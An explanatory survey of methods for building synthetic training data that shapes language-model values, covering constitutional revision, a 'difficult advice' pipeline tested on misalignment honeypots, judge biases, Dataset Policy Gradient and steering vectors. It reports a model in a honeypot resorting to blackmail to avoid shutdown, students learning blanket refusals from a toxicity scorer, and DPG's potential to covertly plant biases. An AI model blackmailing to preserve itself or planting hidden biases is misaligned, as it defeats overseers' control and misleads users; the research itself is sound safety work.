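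The principles can also come from existing documents. In *Statutory AI* (2026), the researchers picked articles of the penal code for each category of harmful request, and the model used them to critique and revise its answers. One advantage of laws is that a public process has already settled their wording. However, the method provides no articles for requests outside these categories, and many bad answers are legal. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, as another example, with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

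Small models are worse at revising their own answers. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the original procedure with Llama 3-8B. According to *Extending the Formalism*, the model became less helpful, and small models risk model collapse, in which training on synthetic text degrades the output. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) had several small open models critique and rewrite their answers to harmful requests. The revision prompt asked for a polite refusal with an explanation, but only R1-Llama, a Llama model trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, consistently turned blunt refusals into constructive ones.

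A revising model may also apply the wrong standard. *Reflect* (2026) tested Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model scores and improves its own answers. The model's feedback sometimes followed principles it had probably learned in earlier training, such as general helpfulness, instead of the constitution in its prompt. Changing the prompts fixed most of this. A developer who wants the data to express an unusual value should expect this problem, because the model's existing values will shift its rewrites back towards its usual behavior.

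The wording of a principle also matters. *C3AI* (2025) finetuned one Llama model with 58 of Anthropic's principles and another with a selected 15. For each principle, a separate Llama-3-8B model then chose between the finetuned model's answers and the baseline's. The finetuned models followed specific, negative principles, such as avoiding harmful content, more easily than broad, positive ones, such as benefiting humanity. The judge was a small Llama model too, so part of the difference may reflect which principles it could recognise in an answer.

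### The "difficult advice" pipeline

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best measurements of how much a rewrite contributes. In their "difficult advice" conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. The technician with the missing temperature checks would be a typical user. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
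2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction to respond in line with the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

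They used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout. Claude Opus 4 is larger and more capable, but it was more prone to agentic misalignment, so it would have been a worse source of values.

The fourth step deals mainly with realism. Under the guidance, system prompts should not all begin with "You are" or claim the model has tools it lacks. When a prompt made such a claim, the model usually rejected the premise instead of addressing the dilemma. User messages should be shorter and less organised than the ones Claude tends to write.

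Training on three million tokens of these conversations lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate on the three honeypots to about 1%. Achieving the same rate with the best dataset built to resemble the honeypots took about 85 million tokens, 28 times as many. Kutasov and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The rate was 2% without the prompt rewrite in step 4, which is within the error bars of the full pipeline, and 19% without the answer rewrite in step 6.

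Claude Sonnet 4 began at 22%, so training on the unrevised conversations barely changed the rate, even though the model that wrote them had been instructed to answer in line with the constitution. But on the honeypot-like data, an instruction alone had brought the rate down to 3%. It's unclear exactly when an instruction is enough, because the two experiments used different instructions and different amounts of data. Still, they show that the same model can write much better training data when it revises a draft than when it answers directly. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could write and revise the answer in a single step.

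The small effect of step 4 should be interpreted cautiously because the honeypots cover only three scenarios. More realistic prompts may have a larger effect on behaviour that these tests do not measure.

### Why advising a user changed the model's own conduct

In the training conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the test Claude itself has the goal, the tools and a reason to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the training carries over because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. An adviser has to explain why one course of action is better than another, so most of the answer is reasoning, which was not true of the unprompted honeypot data.

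The trained model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario fits this account. It considers five options, including raising concerns about the rushed schedule and telling the company's leadership about Kyle's affair, which it rejects as gossip irrelevant to the technical decision. It finds that the chief executive has already approved the plan and concludes that it should comply because the company made the decision through a legitimate process. It might give a similar answer to a user who described the same situation. A typical untrained model calls blackmail an ethical grey area and goes ahead with it because the shutdown would end its work on its goal.

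The ablation rules out the simpler explanation that practice with moral dilemmas was enough, because the conversations without the final rewrite did not work. But Kutasov and colleagues do not report what the rewrite changed. It may have added reasons, or made the answers longer, more cautious or more deferential to human decisions, and any of these changes could have affected the test results.

The training data also resembled the test more closely than its format suggests. The summary from which Claude planned the scenarios described a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. In one sample conversation, which Kutasov and colleagues say they picked at random, a power grid's staff must approve any automated defence that affects more than 10% of network capacity. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the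 delay, and the grid's security architect asks what the threshold should be. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests making human approval faster before giving the machine more authority. Training on such answers exposes the student to many arguments for human control of automated systems before it is tested on accepting its own shutdown. The result is therefore good evidence that values carry over from advice to action, but weaker evidence that they carry over to unrelated subjects.

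The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of failure. It did better than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data.

### How a filter shifts a dataset

Most pipelines also select among the answers. Suppose that a share p of the generated answers shows some value, and that a judge model passes a share a of those answers and a share b of the rest. Out of N answers, the filter keeps N·p·a that show the value and N·(1 − p)·b that do not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of the value in the kept data, where p′ is its new share:

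p′ / (1 − p′) = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ a / b ]

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer shows the value by the ratio of the judge's two pass rates. If a value appears in 20% of answers, and the judge passes 90% of those answers and 30% of the others, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the value appears in 43% of the kept answers. Most of the kept answers still lack the value, even though the judge seems fairly accurate and the developer has discarded 58% of the answers. For the value to appear in 90% of the kept answers, the ratio would have to be 36, so a judge that passes 90% of the answers with the value could pass only one in 40 of the others.

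| Share of answers with the value before filtering | After filtering, a/b = 3 | After filtering, a/b = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 90% |
| 5% | 14% | 65% |
| 1% | 3% | 27% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the generator never writes the wanted answer, the filter has nothing to keep, however good the judge is. For example, if a generator always justifies keeping honest food records by the risk of getting caught, it will never supply an answer about the people who eat the food. Taking more samples helps only if the wanted answer is rare but possible. If a value appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance that at least one of k samples shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ten samples will include a value found in 20% of answers 89% of the time. For a value found in 1% of answers, ten samples will include it less than 10% of the time, and even 100 samples would miss it on more than a third of prompts. When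 the value is that rare, adding an instruction or rewriting the answers is usually more efficient.

The formula also helps explain why filtering achieved so little in the honeypot experiment, where the judge checked only the action. If answers with good and poor reasons passed at similar rates, a/b for good reasons was close to 1, so the share of answers with good reasons barely changed.

The same equation applies to every other feature of the answers. If half the answers are long, and the judge passes 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones, the kept data will be 60% long, whether or not the developer cares about length. A trait that the judge cannot detect has a ratio near 1, so filtering leaves it about as common as before. Repeated rounds of selection can compound even small shifts.

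### What students inherit from a generator

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) studied how finetuning on model-written answers changes a model, first without selecting the answers and then with selection. For the first part, they had LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca dataset, which are ordinary questions and tasks. They finetuned LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral on each set of answers and compared the six resulting models with the originals on measures including social bias, toxicity and style. They call the changes "passive inheritance".

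Students often did not come to resemble their teachers, although the term suggests that they do. LLaMa2-13B's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on answers from LLaMa2-7B, whose own score was only 5.7. LLaMa2-7B became less biased about gender after training on Mixtral's answers, even though Mixtral was the more biased of the two. Mixtral's answers on a set of test questions averaged 148 tokens and LLaMa2-7B's averaged 197, but after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral averaged 346. A developer therefore can't predict a student's values by testing the teacher alone.

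Toxicity rose in five of the six students on prompts chosen to provoke it. It was measured as expected maximum toxicity, which takes the score of the worst of 25 completions for each prompt and averages it across prompts. Mixtral's score rose from 65 to 87 after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, well above LLaMa2-7B's own 72. It also rose from 65 to 71 when Mixtral trained on its own answers, so another model's traits cannot explain all of the increase. Shimabucoro and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ordinary finetuning makes models forget their safety training.

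### Choosing among sampled answers

In the second part, Shimabucoro and colleagues collected several answers to each prompt and trained student models only on the best-scoring one, a method they call "active inheritance". The candidates came either from five different models or from ten attempts by LLaMa2-7B. Any score works, because training doesn't need to pass a gradient through it. As a control, they trained other students on answers picked at random from the same candidates.

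| Student and source of answers | Toxicity: before | Random pick | Lowest toxicity | Length: before | Random pick | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B, one model | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Mixtral, one model | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| LLaMa2-7B, five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 | 196 | 344 | 326 |
| Mixtral, five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 | 148 | 303 | 321 |

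Selection had a strong effect on toxicity, cutting it by 21 to 29 points compared with the original model, while random picks left it about the same or made it worse. The length results show why the comparison with random picks matters. Shimabucoro and colleagues report that selection increased length by up to 116%, but random picks from the same candidates increased it by 105%, and in one case they produced longer answers than selection did. The result for lexical diversity was between these two, with selection beating random picks in every case.

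For toxicity, the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, and the Perspective API, an automatic scorer, both chose the training answers and graded the results. The students learned to write text that this scorer rates as harmless, sometimes by refusing. In one of the paper's examples, a model that continued a political rant before training replies afterwards that it cannot produce profanity or insults. Mixtral's average score across seven general benchmarks also fell by 1.5 to 3 points. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that optimising one measure can change others that they did not monitor.

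More candidates did not always help. When they went from 5 to 25 candidates per prompt, lexical diversity kept improving but length did not.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Toxicity is an easier target than most values because a classifier can score a short text for toxicity without knowing the situation. Selection achieved much less in the more complicated scenarios of the 2026 honeypot experiment.

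### Errors and biases of judge models

A judge affects the data through its two pass rates, and both depend on what the judge learned. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested this by having their student models judge pairs of answers. After training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral agreed with human raters 9.9 percentage points less often and chose answers from LLaMa2-based models 4.4 points more often. After training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMa2-7B shifted towards answers from the Mixtral family and agreed with humans 4.6 points more often. Training on Mixtral's answers also made both judges favour longer answers by about three points. If a developer uses one family of models to both write and judge the data, the filter will tend to favour that family's habits, including its values.

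The base model influenced a judge's preferences more than the finetuning data did in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a study of reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. The researchers scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to identify the values behind the highest and lowest scores. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma, and the same differences appeared in the probabilities that the two base models assign to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on each base with the same data. Replacing a judge with one built on another base model may therefore replace one bias with another, so a developer should at least compare which answers the two judges keep.

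Judges can also be too confident. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model reads two answers and a principle and picks the more harmless answer. These choices train a preference model, which then supplies the reward for RL. Bai and colleagues found that the judge chose better when it reasoned step by step first, but its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1. Students trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Because the judge's stated confidence did not reflect how often it was right, the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80%.

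Even with this correction, too much RL against the preference model made some models overly harsh or prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The judge had presumably favoured such reassurance in moderation, and training then made it appear in almost every reply to a harmful prompt. Choosing a random principle for each comparison made the preference model more robust, and principles that discouraged overreaction also seemed to help.

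Human judges have introduced biases of their own. Bai and colleagues explain that crowdworkers in an earlier project rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. For the 2022 comparisons, they told workers to prefer the answer that explained the objections to a request when both answers were equally harmless. Developers can put the same instruction in a model judge's prompt, but only after someone notices the problem.

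### Rewarding the generator for its effect on the student

A judge rates the text, but the developer cares about how the text changes the student. The results on passive inheritance show that the rating may not predict that change. Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), the method that Thrush and colleagues used to embed a QR code in a student's weights, measures the change in the student directly and uses that measurement to train the generator.

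*Learning To Simulate* (2018) used the same general idea earlier, training a policy to set the parameters of a data simulator. The policy's reward was the validation accuracy of a model trained on the simulated data. This gives one reward per dataset, which is far too little information when the generator is a language model and each dataset contains thousands of texts.

DPG gives every text its own reward. Let A(D, w) be the student after training on dataset D, where the loss on text xᵢ has weight wᵢ, and let Φ be the property that the developer wants to increase. In the actual training run all the weights equal 1. The reward for text xᵢ is

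τᵢ = ∂Φ(A(D, w)) / ∂wᵢ, evaluated at w = 1

This is the amount by which Φ would change if that text counted slightly more. Computing it requires differentiating through the student's whole training run, a calculation known as a metagradient. The generator's parameters θ then move in the direction

Σᵢ τᵢ ∇_θ log π_θ(xᵢ)

where π_θ(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator writes xᵢ. Texts that helped become more likely and texts that hurt become less likely. Then the student resets, the generator writes a new dataset, and the process repeats.

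Thrush and colleagues prove that this direction approximates the ideal one, which would account for the whole dataset at once. For T steps of plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B, and under smoothness assumptions, the error is at most of order

η^(1/4) · B^(−1/2) + √(ηT)

so it shrinks as batches grow and the learning rate falls. The experiments only partly match the theorem. Generators trained with plain gradient descent inside the loop failed, while those that used Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, succeeded. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam but have not proved it.

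In the experiments, the generator was a small Llama 3.2 model prompted to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and keep all their content. For the QR code, it wrote 98,304 paraphrases for each of 200 updates, or almost 20 million texts, to set 441 weights in GPT-2. The researchers had the resources for only one run. In another experiment, Φ rewarded a student for predicting a set of Spanish stories. The prompt didn't mention Spanish or fiction, but the generator began to write stories and then switched to Spanish. By then the reward had overridden the prompt, and the generator no longer paraphrased the articles at all.

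The comparison with a conventional judge is the most useful result for anyone who selects data by score. Thrush and colleagues trained another generator using a language classifier that rewarded text for looking Spanish. The generator ended up repeating a few Spanish words endlessly. A measure of what the student learned could distinguish such text from useful Spanish, but the classifier could not. This is a more extreme form of the failure that produced the stock phrases in Constitutional AI.

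To apply DPG to values, a developer could set Φ to the difference between the log-probabilities that the student assigns to honest and dishonest answers on a fixed set of questions. Nobody has published this experiment, and the tests of DPG so far used models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The generator would optimise for that difference, so the student could learn to prefer honest wording on those questions without becoming more honest elsewhere. Reading the data might not reveal this. When the target was a pattern in GPT-2's weights, the generator's texts still looked like normal paraphrases. Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the same method to plant a bias.

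## Steering the model's internal activations

Training a generator for its effect on the student takes many full training runs. Developers can use far less compute by keeping the generator's weights fixed and adding a steering vector to its activations, the few thousand numbers that each layer computes for each token. They can also add a steering vector to the student during training, usually to keep it from learning an unwanted trait.

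### Making and applying a vector

A steering vector comes from comparing answers that show a trait with answers that do not. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, made one for an "evil" persona. They had a model answer a set of questions in an evil persona and again in the opposite persona, and a judge model removed answers that did not fit. They then ran the model they wanted to steer on both sets and averaged its activations h at each layer ℓ:

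v_ℓ = (mean of h_ℓ over answers with the trait) − (mean of h_ℓ over answers without it)

This procedure comes from a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who called the result a persona vector. The subtraction should cancel whatever the two sets share, such as subject matter, but any other consistent difference between them, such as in length or tone, stays in the vector.

To steer the model, developers add the vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs:

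h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + αv_ℓ

The coefficient α sets how strongly steering pushes the model towards the trait, or away from it when α is negative. The effect also depends on the length of v and the size of the model's ordinary activations, so α has no common scale. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used values from 25 to 100 for Gemma 2 models but only 1 to 4 for Llama 3.1 models, which often produced repetition or empty answers at the higher settings. Developers therefore have to search for a good α for each model and layer.

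An instruction is part of the text, so the model can apply it where it is relevant and weigh it against the rest of the prompt. A steering vector shifts the activations in the same way whatever the subject, but developers can adjust its strength continuously. For simple traits, the two may work in much the same way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a vector could reproduce most of the effect of prompts such as "You love cats". It seems less likely that a single vector could reproduce the effect of Anthropic's conglomerate instruction, which asks a model to object loudly to an unjust rule and still leave the decision to humans.

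### Steered answers as training data

Safety classifiers need examples of bad answers, which well-trained models rarely write. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo 2 models to write answers showing unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination (stating invented facts) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They computed each steering vector from 128 pairs of examples. A judge model scored how strongly an answer showed the trait (concept alignment), and a reward model scored coherence. The researchers measured diversity within answers by their vocabulary, and diversity across a dataset by how far the text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well.

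As α rose, the answers generally showed the trait more strongly but became less coherent. Diversity across the dataset fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and trait, with correlations as strong as −0.93. Diversity within single answers fell much less, so a developer who checks answers one at a time could miss the drop across the dataset.

Deshpande and colleagues then replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered ones, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on real answers. For three of the four traits, the best steered dataset produced a better classifier than a dataset written from adversarial prompts. But they compared many steered datasets with only one prompted dataset for each trait, so picking the best steered one gave steering an advantage. Across all settings, steering beat prompting in only 41 of 136 cases, and never for toxicity. The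 datasets that showed a trait most strongly tended to produce worse classifiers. A combined score for alignment, coherence and diversity was a more consistent guide for choosing α, although its correlation with classifier performance was at most 0.49 in the main experiment.

Cegin and colleagues used steering to generate text in 11 languages, most of them with little training data. They tested two kinds of vector. A language vector is the mean activation on text in one language minus the mean activation on text in the others. A quality vector is the mean activation on human-written text minus the mean activation on the same text after machine translation into another language and back. Four models wrote labelled examples for classifying sentiment and topic, with and without steering.

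When the researchers chose the best α for each case on validation data, steering usually helped. Without examples in the prompt, it raised the classifiers' average F1 score by 1.7 to 4.6 points, depending on the model, layer and vector. With examples, the gain was 0.7 to 3 points. Accuracy fell for some languages, including Hebrew and Danish with some models, and fewer than half of the differences were statistically significant. Quality steering at an early layer improved 98% of cases when α was chosen separately for each, but only 80% when the same α was used for every language.

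In these experiments, steering often made the data more diverse, particularly with smaller models and no examples in the prompt, so steering does not always reduce variety. The effect may depend on what the vector points towards, since human writing is a broader target than a particular kind of bad answer.

Both studies trained classifiers, which only sort text into categories. Neither trained a student's values.

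### What a student learns from a steered generator

Blank and colleagues added vectors for traits such as happiness, pirate speech and conciseness to a model, had the steered model write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those sequences. The copy's activations shifted in the direction of the vector in every case, even when the vector was random. Its behaviour changed only when the vector had a clear effect on the steered model's answers to ordinary prompts. The copy did not pick up baby talk or Gen-Z slang, whose vectors seldom produced those styles in the steered model.

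This suggests that developers can run a quick check before producing a dataset by steering the generator on ordinary questions and seeing whether the value appears. It also suggests that a student can learn the vector's side effects along with the intended trait. But these traits are styles and preferences, so the result may not extend to values. The effect was also weaker and less consistent when Blank and colleagues trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on.

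A steered model can also teach the student directly. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a vector that points towards correct, short attempts at a problem. A frozen copy of the model, steered with this vector, is given the student's partial answer and acts as the teacher for the next token. This resembles on-policy context distillation, with a vector in place of the instruction. The method is meant to make reasoning more efficient, but the same design could use a vector that represents a value.

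### Steering the samples used in reinforcement learning

RL, like a filter, can only favour behaviour that appears in some of the model's attempts. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, address this by steering the attempts. Their method, vector-steered policy optimization, has four steps:

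1. A stronger model rewrites 200 of the model's answers in two opposite ways, such as expert and elementary explanations, and the difference in activations gives the vector.
2. The model answers each prompt several times at different strengths, for example α = −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
3. Each attempt g receives the reward r_g = r₀ + wα_g, where r₀ is the score for the task and w sets the importance of the behaviour.
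4. GRPO updates the model without the vector, so that it learns to produce the successful answers unsteered.

In the test most relevant to values, Qwen3-4B answered questions that included misleading statements from the user. The original model answered 23.6% correctly. After VSPO, it answered 64.2% correctly and agreed with the false statements less often. In another test, which aimed for more expert explanations, VSPO raised the expertise score from 26.3 to 64.3, while GRPO with an added reward for expertise reached only 30.6. The steered attempts also stayed closer to the model's usual output than prompted or rewritten ones did, which makes them easier for the model to learn from.

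The reward in step 3 depends on the strength of the vector, and no judge checks whether the behaviour appeared. If a vector for candour mainly made answers blunt, training would reward bluntness. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem with a fixed set of actions, VSPO can need fewer updates than ordinary reward shaping if steering makes the desired action sufficiently more likely. They say the method's main limitation is that it depends on a good vector.

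### Screening data with persona vectors

Persona vectors can also help developers inspect a dataset before training. The developer runs the model on each example and projects its activations onto the trait's vector:

score = mean over answer tokens t of hₜ · v / ‖v‖

A high score means the model's activations while reading the answer resemble its activations when it shows the trait. The subject of a text also affects the score, so comparisons work best between answers to the same questions.

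*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this kind of screening on two datasets that implanted the same false facts in Qwen3.6-27B in different ways. The researchers prepared vectors for eight undesirable traits, and each vector perfectly separated held-out examples of its trait from other text. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two datasets on every fact, and the researchers could not interpret even that difference as a clear sign of misalignment. A vector that works perfectly on clear examples can therefore be a poor screen for real training data. The method also detects only traits that someone has already made a vector for, so it would miss problems the developer had not anticipated.

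### Preventative steering

If a dataset contains an unwanted trait but is too useful to discard, developers can add the trait's vector throughout finetuning and remove it afterwards. Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with training answers that recommended manipulation and abuse. A judge model scored the finetuned models for evil from 0 to 100. Ordinary finetuning produced a score of 91.7. Steering at strength α = 2 reduced it to 33.3, and α = 9 reduced it to 2.8. On a milder dataset, α = 2 reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

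Stronger steering also blocked harmless learning. In another version of the dataset, every answer was in capital letters. Ordinary finetuning taught the model to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. Steering at α = 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and α values of 3 or more prevented most of this learning. A developer who uses steering to keep the student from learning one trait in the data has to accept that it will also fail to learn some of the rest.

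The vector has to match the trait fairly well. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Preventative steering can also weaken a trait the model already has. Inoculation prompting did this much less in the same experiments. However, most of the evil that remained after steering disappeared when the model was tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Developers therefore need to test the model with the training prompt as well as with others, as they do with inoculation.

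The method can be useful even when the data contains nothing bad. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Finetuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more, perhaps because new facts and invented ones are both unfamiliar to it. Finetuning with preventative steering left hallucination at its original level and raised accuracy to 79%. When the researchers instead finetuned the model normally and subtracted the vector whenever it answered, the same reduction in hallucination left accuracy at 37%.

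They also applied preventative steering while training on harmless medical data. The model's sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their usual levels to about zero. That may be welcome, but it would be an unintended change for a developer who wanted to keep the model's behaviour fixed.

### Why adding a trait can prevent its learning

Training changes a model's weights so that it better predicts the answers in the data. If those answers are malicious, the model usually predicts them better when its activations are further along the evil vector, so training changes the weights to move the activations in that direction. Steering adds this shift to the activations in advance.

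A simplified example shows the effect. Let a be the model's own activation along v, with the value a₀ before training, and suppose that the data fits best when the total is m. Ordinary training moves a from a₀ to m. With the vector present the total is a + α, so training moves the weights until

a = m − α

The developer then removes the vector, and a stays at m − α. If α is smaller than m − a₀, the trait grows less than it would have without the vector. If α is larger than m − a₀, the trait ends up weaker than before training. On harmless data m is about a₀, so any positive α weakens the trait, which fits what Chen and Arditi found.

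Grant and colleagues measured this reversal in a real model. The effect of α on the total loss L is

dL/dα = Σₜ ∇L(hₜ) · v

As α increases, the loss falls until the added activation reaches the amount that best fits the data. Beyond that point the loss rises, and training pushes the model away from the trait. In the main case the loss was lowest near α = 0.75, well below the value of 2 that the experiments normally used. Steered training moved the model's activations, measured without the vector, 7.0 units lower along the evil direction, whereas ordinary finetuning moved them 5.7 units higher.

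People often explain preventative steering by saying that the vector supplies the trait, so the weights have nothing left to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient directly, without adding a vector. Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction barely changed the evil score, which fell from 90.0 to 89.6. Forcing the component to point away from evil lowered the score to 0.5. Successful prevention therefore seems to require pressure against the trait in that direction, and removing the pressure to learn it is evidently not enough. This accounts for only part of the effect, because when they removed the component during preventative steering, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the result of undefended training.

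Computing the gradient before training is a quick way to test whether a vector will protect against a trait. The test correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would do little against evil. One exception was hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where the vector strongly reversed the gradient but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

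### An audit of side effects on refusal

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also preserved refusals. They finetuned three models on data that promotes sycophancy or hallucination, applying preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured attack success, which is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench collection that a model fulfils.

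| Trait in the data | Model | Trait expression at α = 3 | Attack success at α = 0 | Attack success at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

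Without steering, trait expression was between 89% and 100% in all six cases. Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where all three models still hallucinated over 96% of the time. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within each series and coherence did not fall, so the usual checks would have missed the change in refusals.

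One possible reason is that models often avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. A vector made from such examples would partly encode the difference between answering and declining, and training against it would make refusals more likely. Attack success without steering was also much higher after training on hallucination data than on sycophancy data, so steering may mostly have prevented damage that the data would have done. Tang and colleagues measured attack success only in finetuned models, so their results don't show whether any model was safer after finetuning than before.

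The effect of sycophancy steering on safety varied by benchmark. For Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result did not change, while the score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a third benchmark, compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues describe the sycophancy shifts as modest, but a developer who used only XSTest would have seen a serious loss of safety. Each result comes from a single run without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be noise. The fall in attack success under hallucination steering is less likely to be noise, because it was large and appeared in all three models.

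### Why vectors are unreliable

A vector is named after the examples used to compute it, but it can have other effects. In the Llama models that Cegin and colleagues tested, the language and quality vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions for most languages, yet both often improved the data. For Slovak, at an early layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, they raised the F1 score by 4.0 and 4.3 points. Nearly opposite vectors cannot both have helped by moving the text towards the same property. Some of the gain may have come from disturbing the model's usual output, or from choosing the best α afterwards. The researchers compared steering with unsteered prompts, and a comparison with random vectors would help to separate these explanations.

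Part of a vector may also lie outside the range of activations that the model produces in normal use. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates the parts of each vector inside and outside this range, and tries to minimise the outside part because it may make answers incoherent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes pairs of traits for which, when their vectors are combined, one vector suppresses the other's trait or both traits become weaker. A developer who adds vectors for honesty and kindness therefore can't assume that the data will show both.

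Steering hardly changes some traits, such as toxicity in OLMo 2. Deshpande and colleagues note that, in earlier research, vectors that worked on average could still push a substantial share of individual answers in the wrong direction. A steered dataset with a good average score could therefore contain many examples that teach the opposite of the intended value.

Values may be harder to steer than styles, because the same value calls for different actions in different situations. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds vectors for the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory from pairs of answers that differ in how strongly they express a value, and adds them while the model answers users. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested whether steering carries over from simple persona examples to moral dilemmas. On Gemma-3-1B, ordinary vector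 addition "fails entirely" to carry over, while the paper's own method, which learns the intervention by gradient descent, did much better than simple prompting. This result comes from a small model, in a paper that proposes a competing method. But if it holds more widely, a vector made from simple examples of honesty could produce thousands of honest-sounding answers that give the student little help with a dilemma like the food technician's.

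## Documents that explain the intended values

A set of good answers usually fits more than one value. Suppose a student trains on a thousand answers telling people like the food technician to report the missed checks. It could learn honesty, fear of inspectors or deference to supervisors, since all three lead to the same advice. They would lead to different advice only in a new situation, such as when no inspector is coming and the supervisor wants the false figures. Developers can write examples for only some of these situations. They can also train the student on documents that explain which value the answers are based on, and why.

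Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what such documents do. Let D be the example answers, and let v₁ and v₂ be two values that could explain them:

p(v₁ | D) / p(v₂ | D) = [ p(v₁) / p(v₂) ] × [ p(D | v₁) / p(D | v₂) ]

If the answers are equally likely under both values, the last factor is 1, and adding more answers of the same kind doesn't change the odds. The result then depends on which value was more likely before finetuning, and documents can change that. The formula is a useful guide to when documents should help, although finetuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

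### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with preferences about cheese. They wrote two model specs that give different reasons for preferring the same cheeses. In one, the model favours affordable things, and in the other, it favours American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents, one for each spec. Then they finetuned both on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

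The copy trained on affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

An independent reproduction gave weaker results. The researchers behind *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to separate two effects, because documents about America could make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese. If T is the strength of the value after training, the effect of the combination alone is

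T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)

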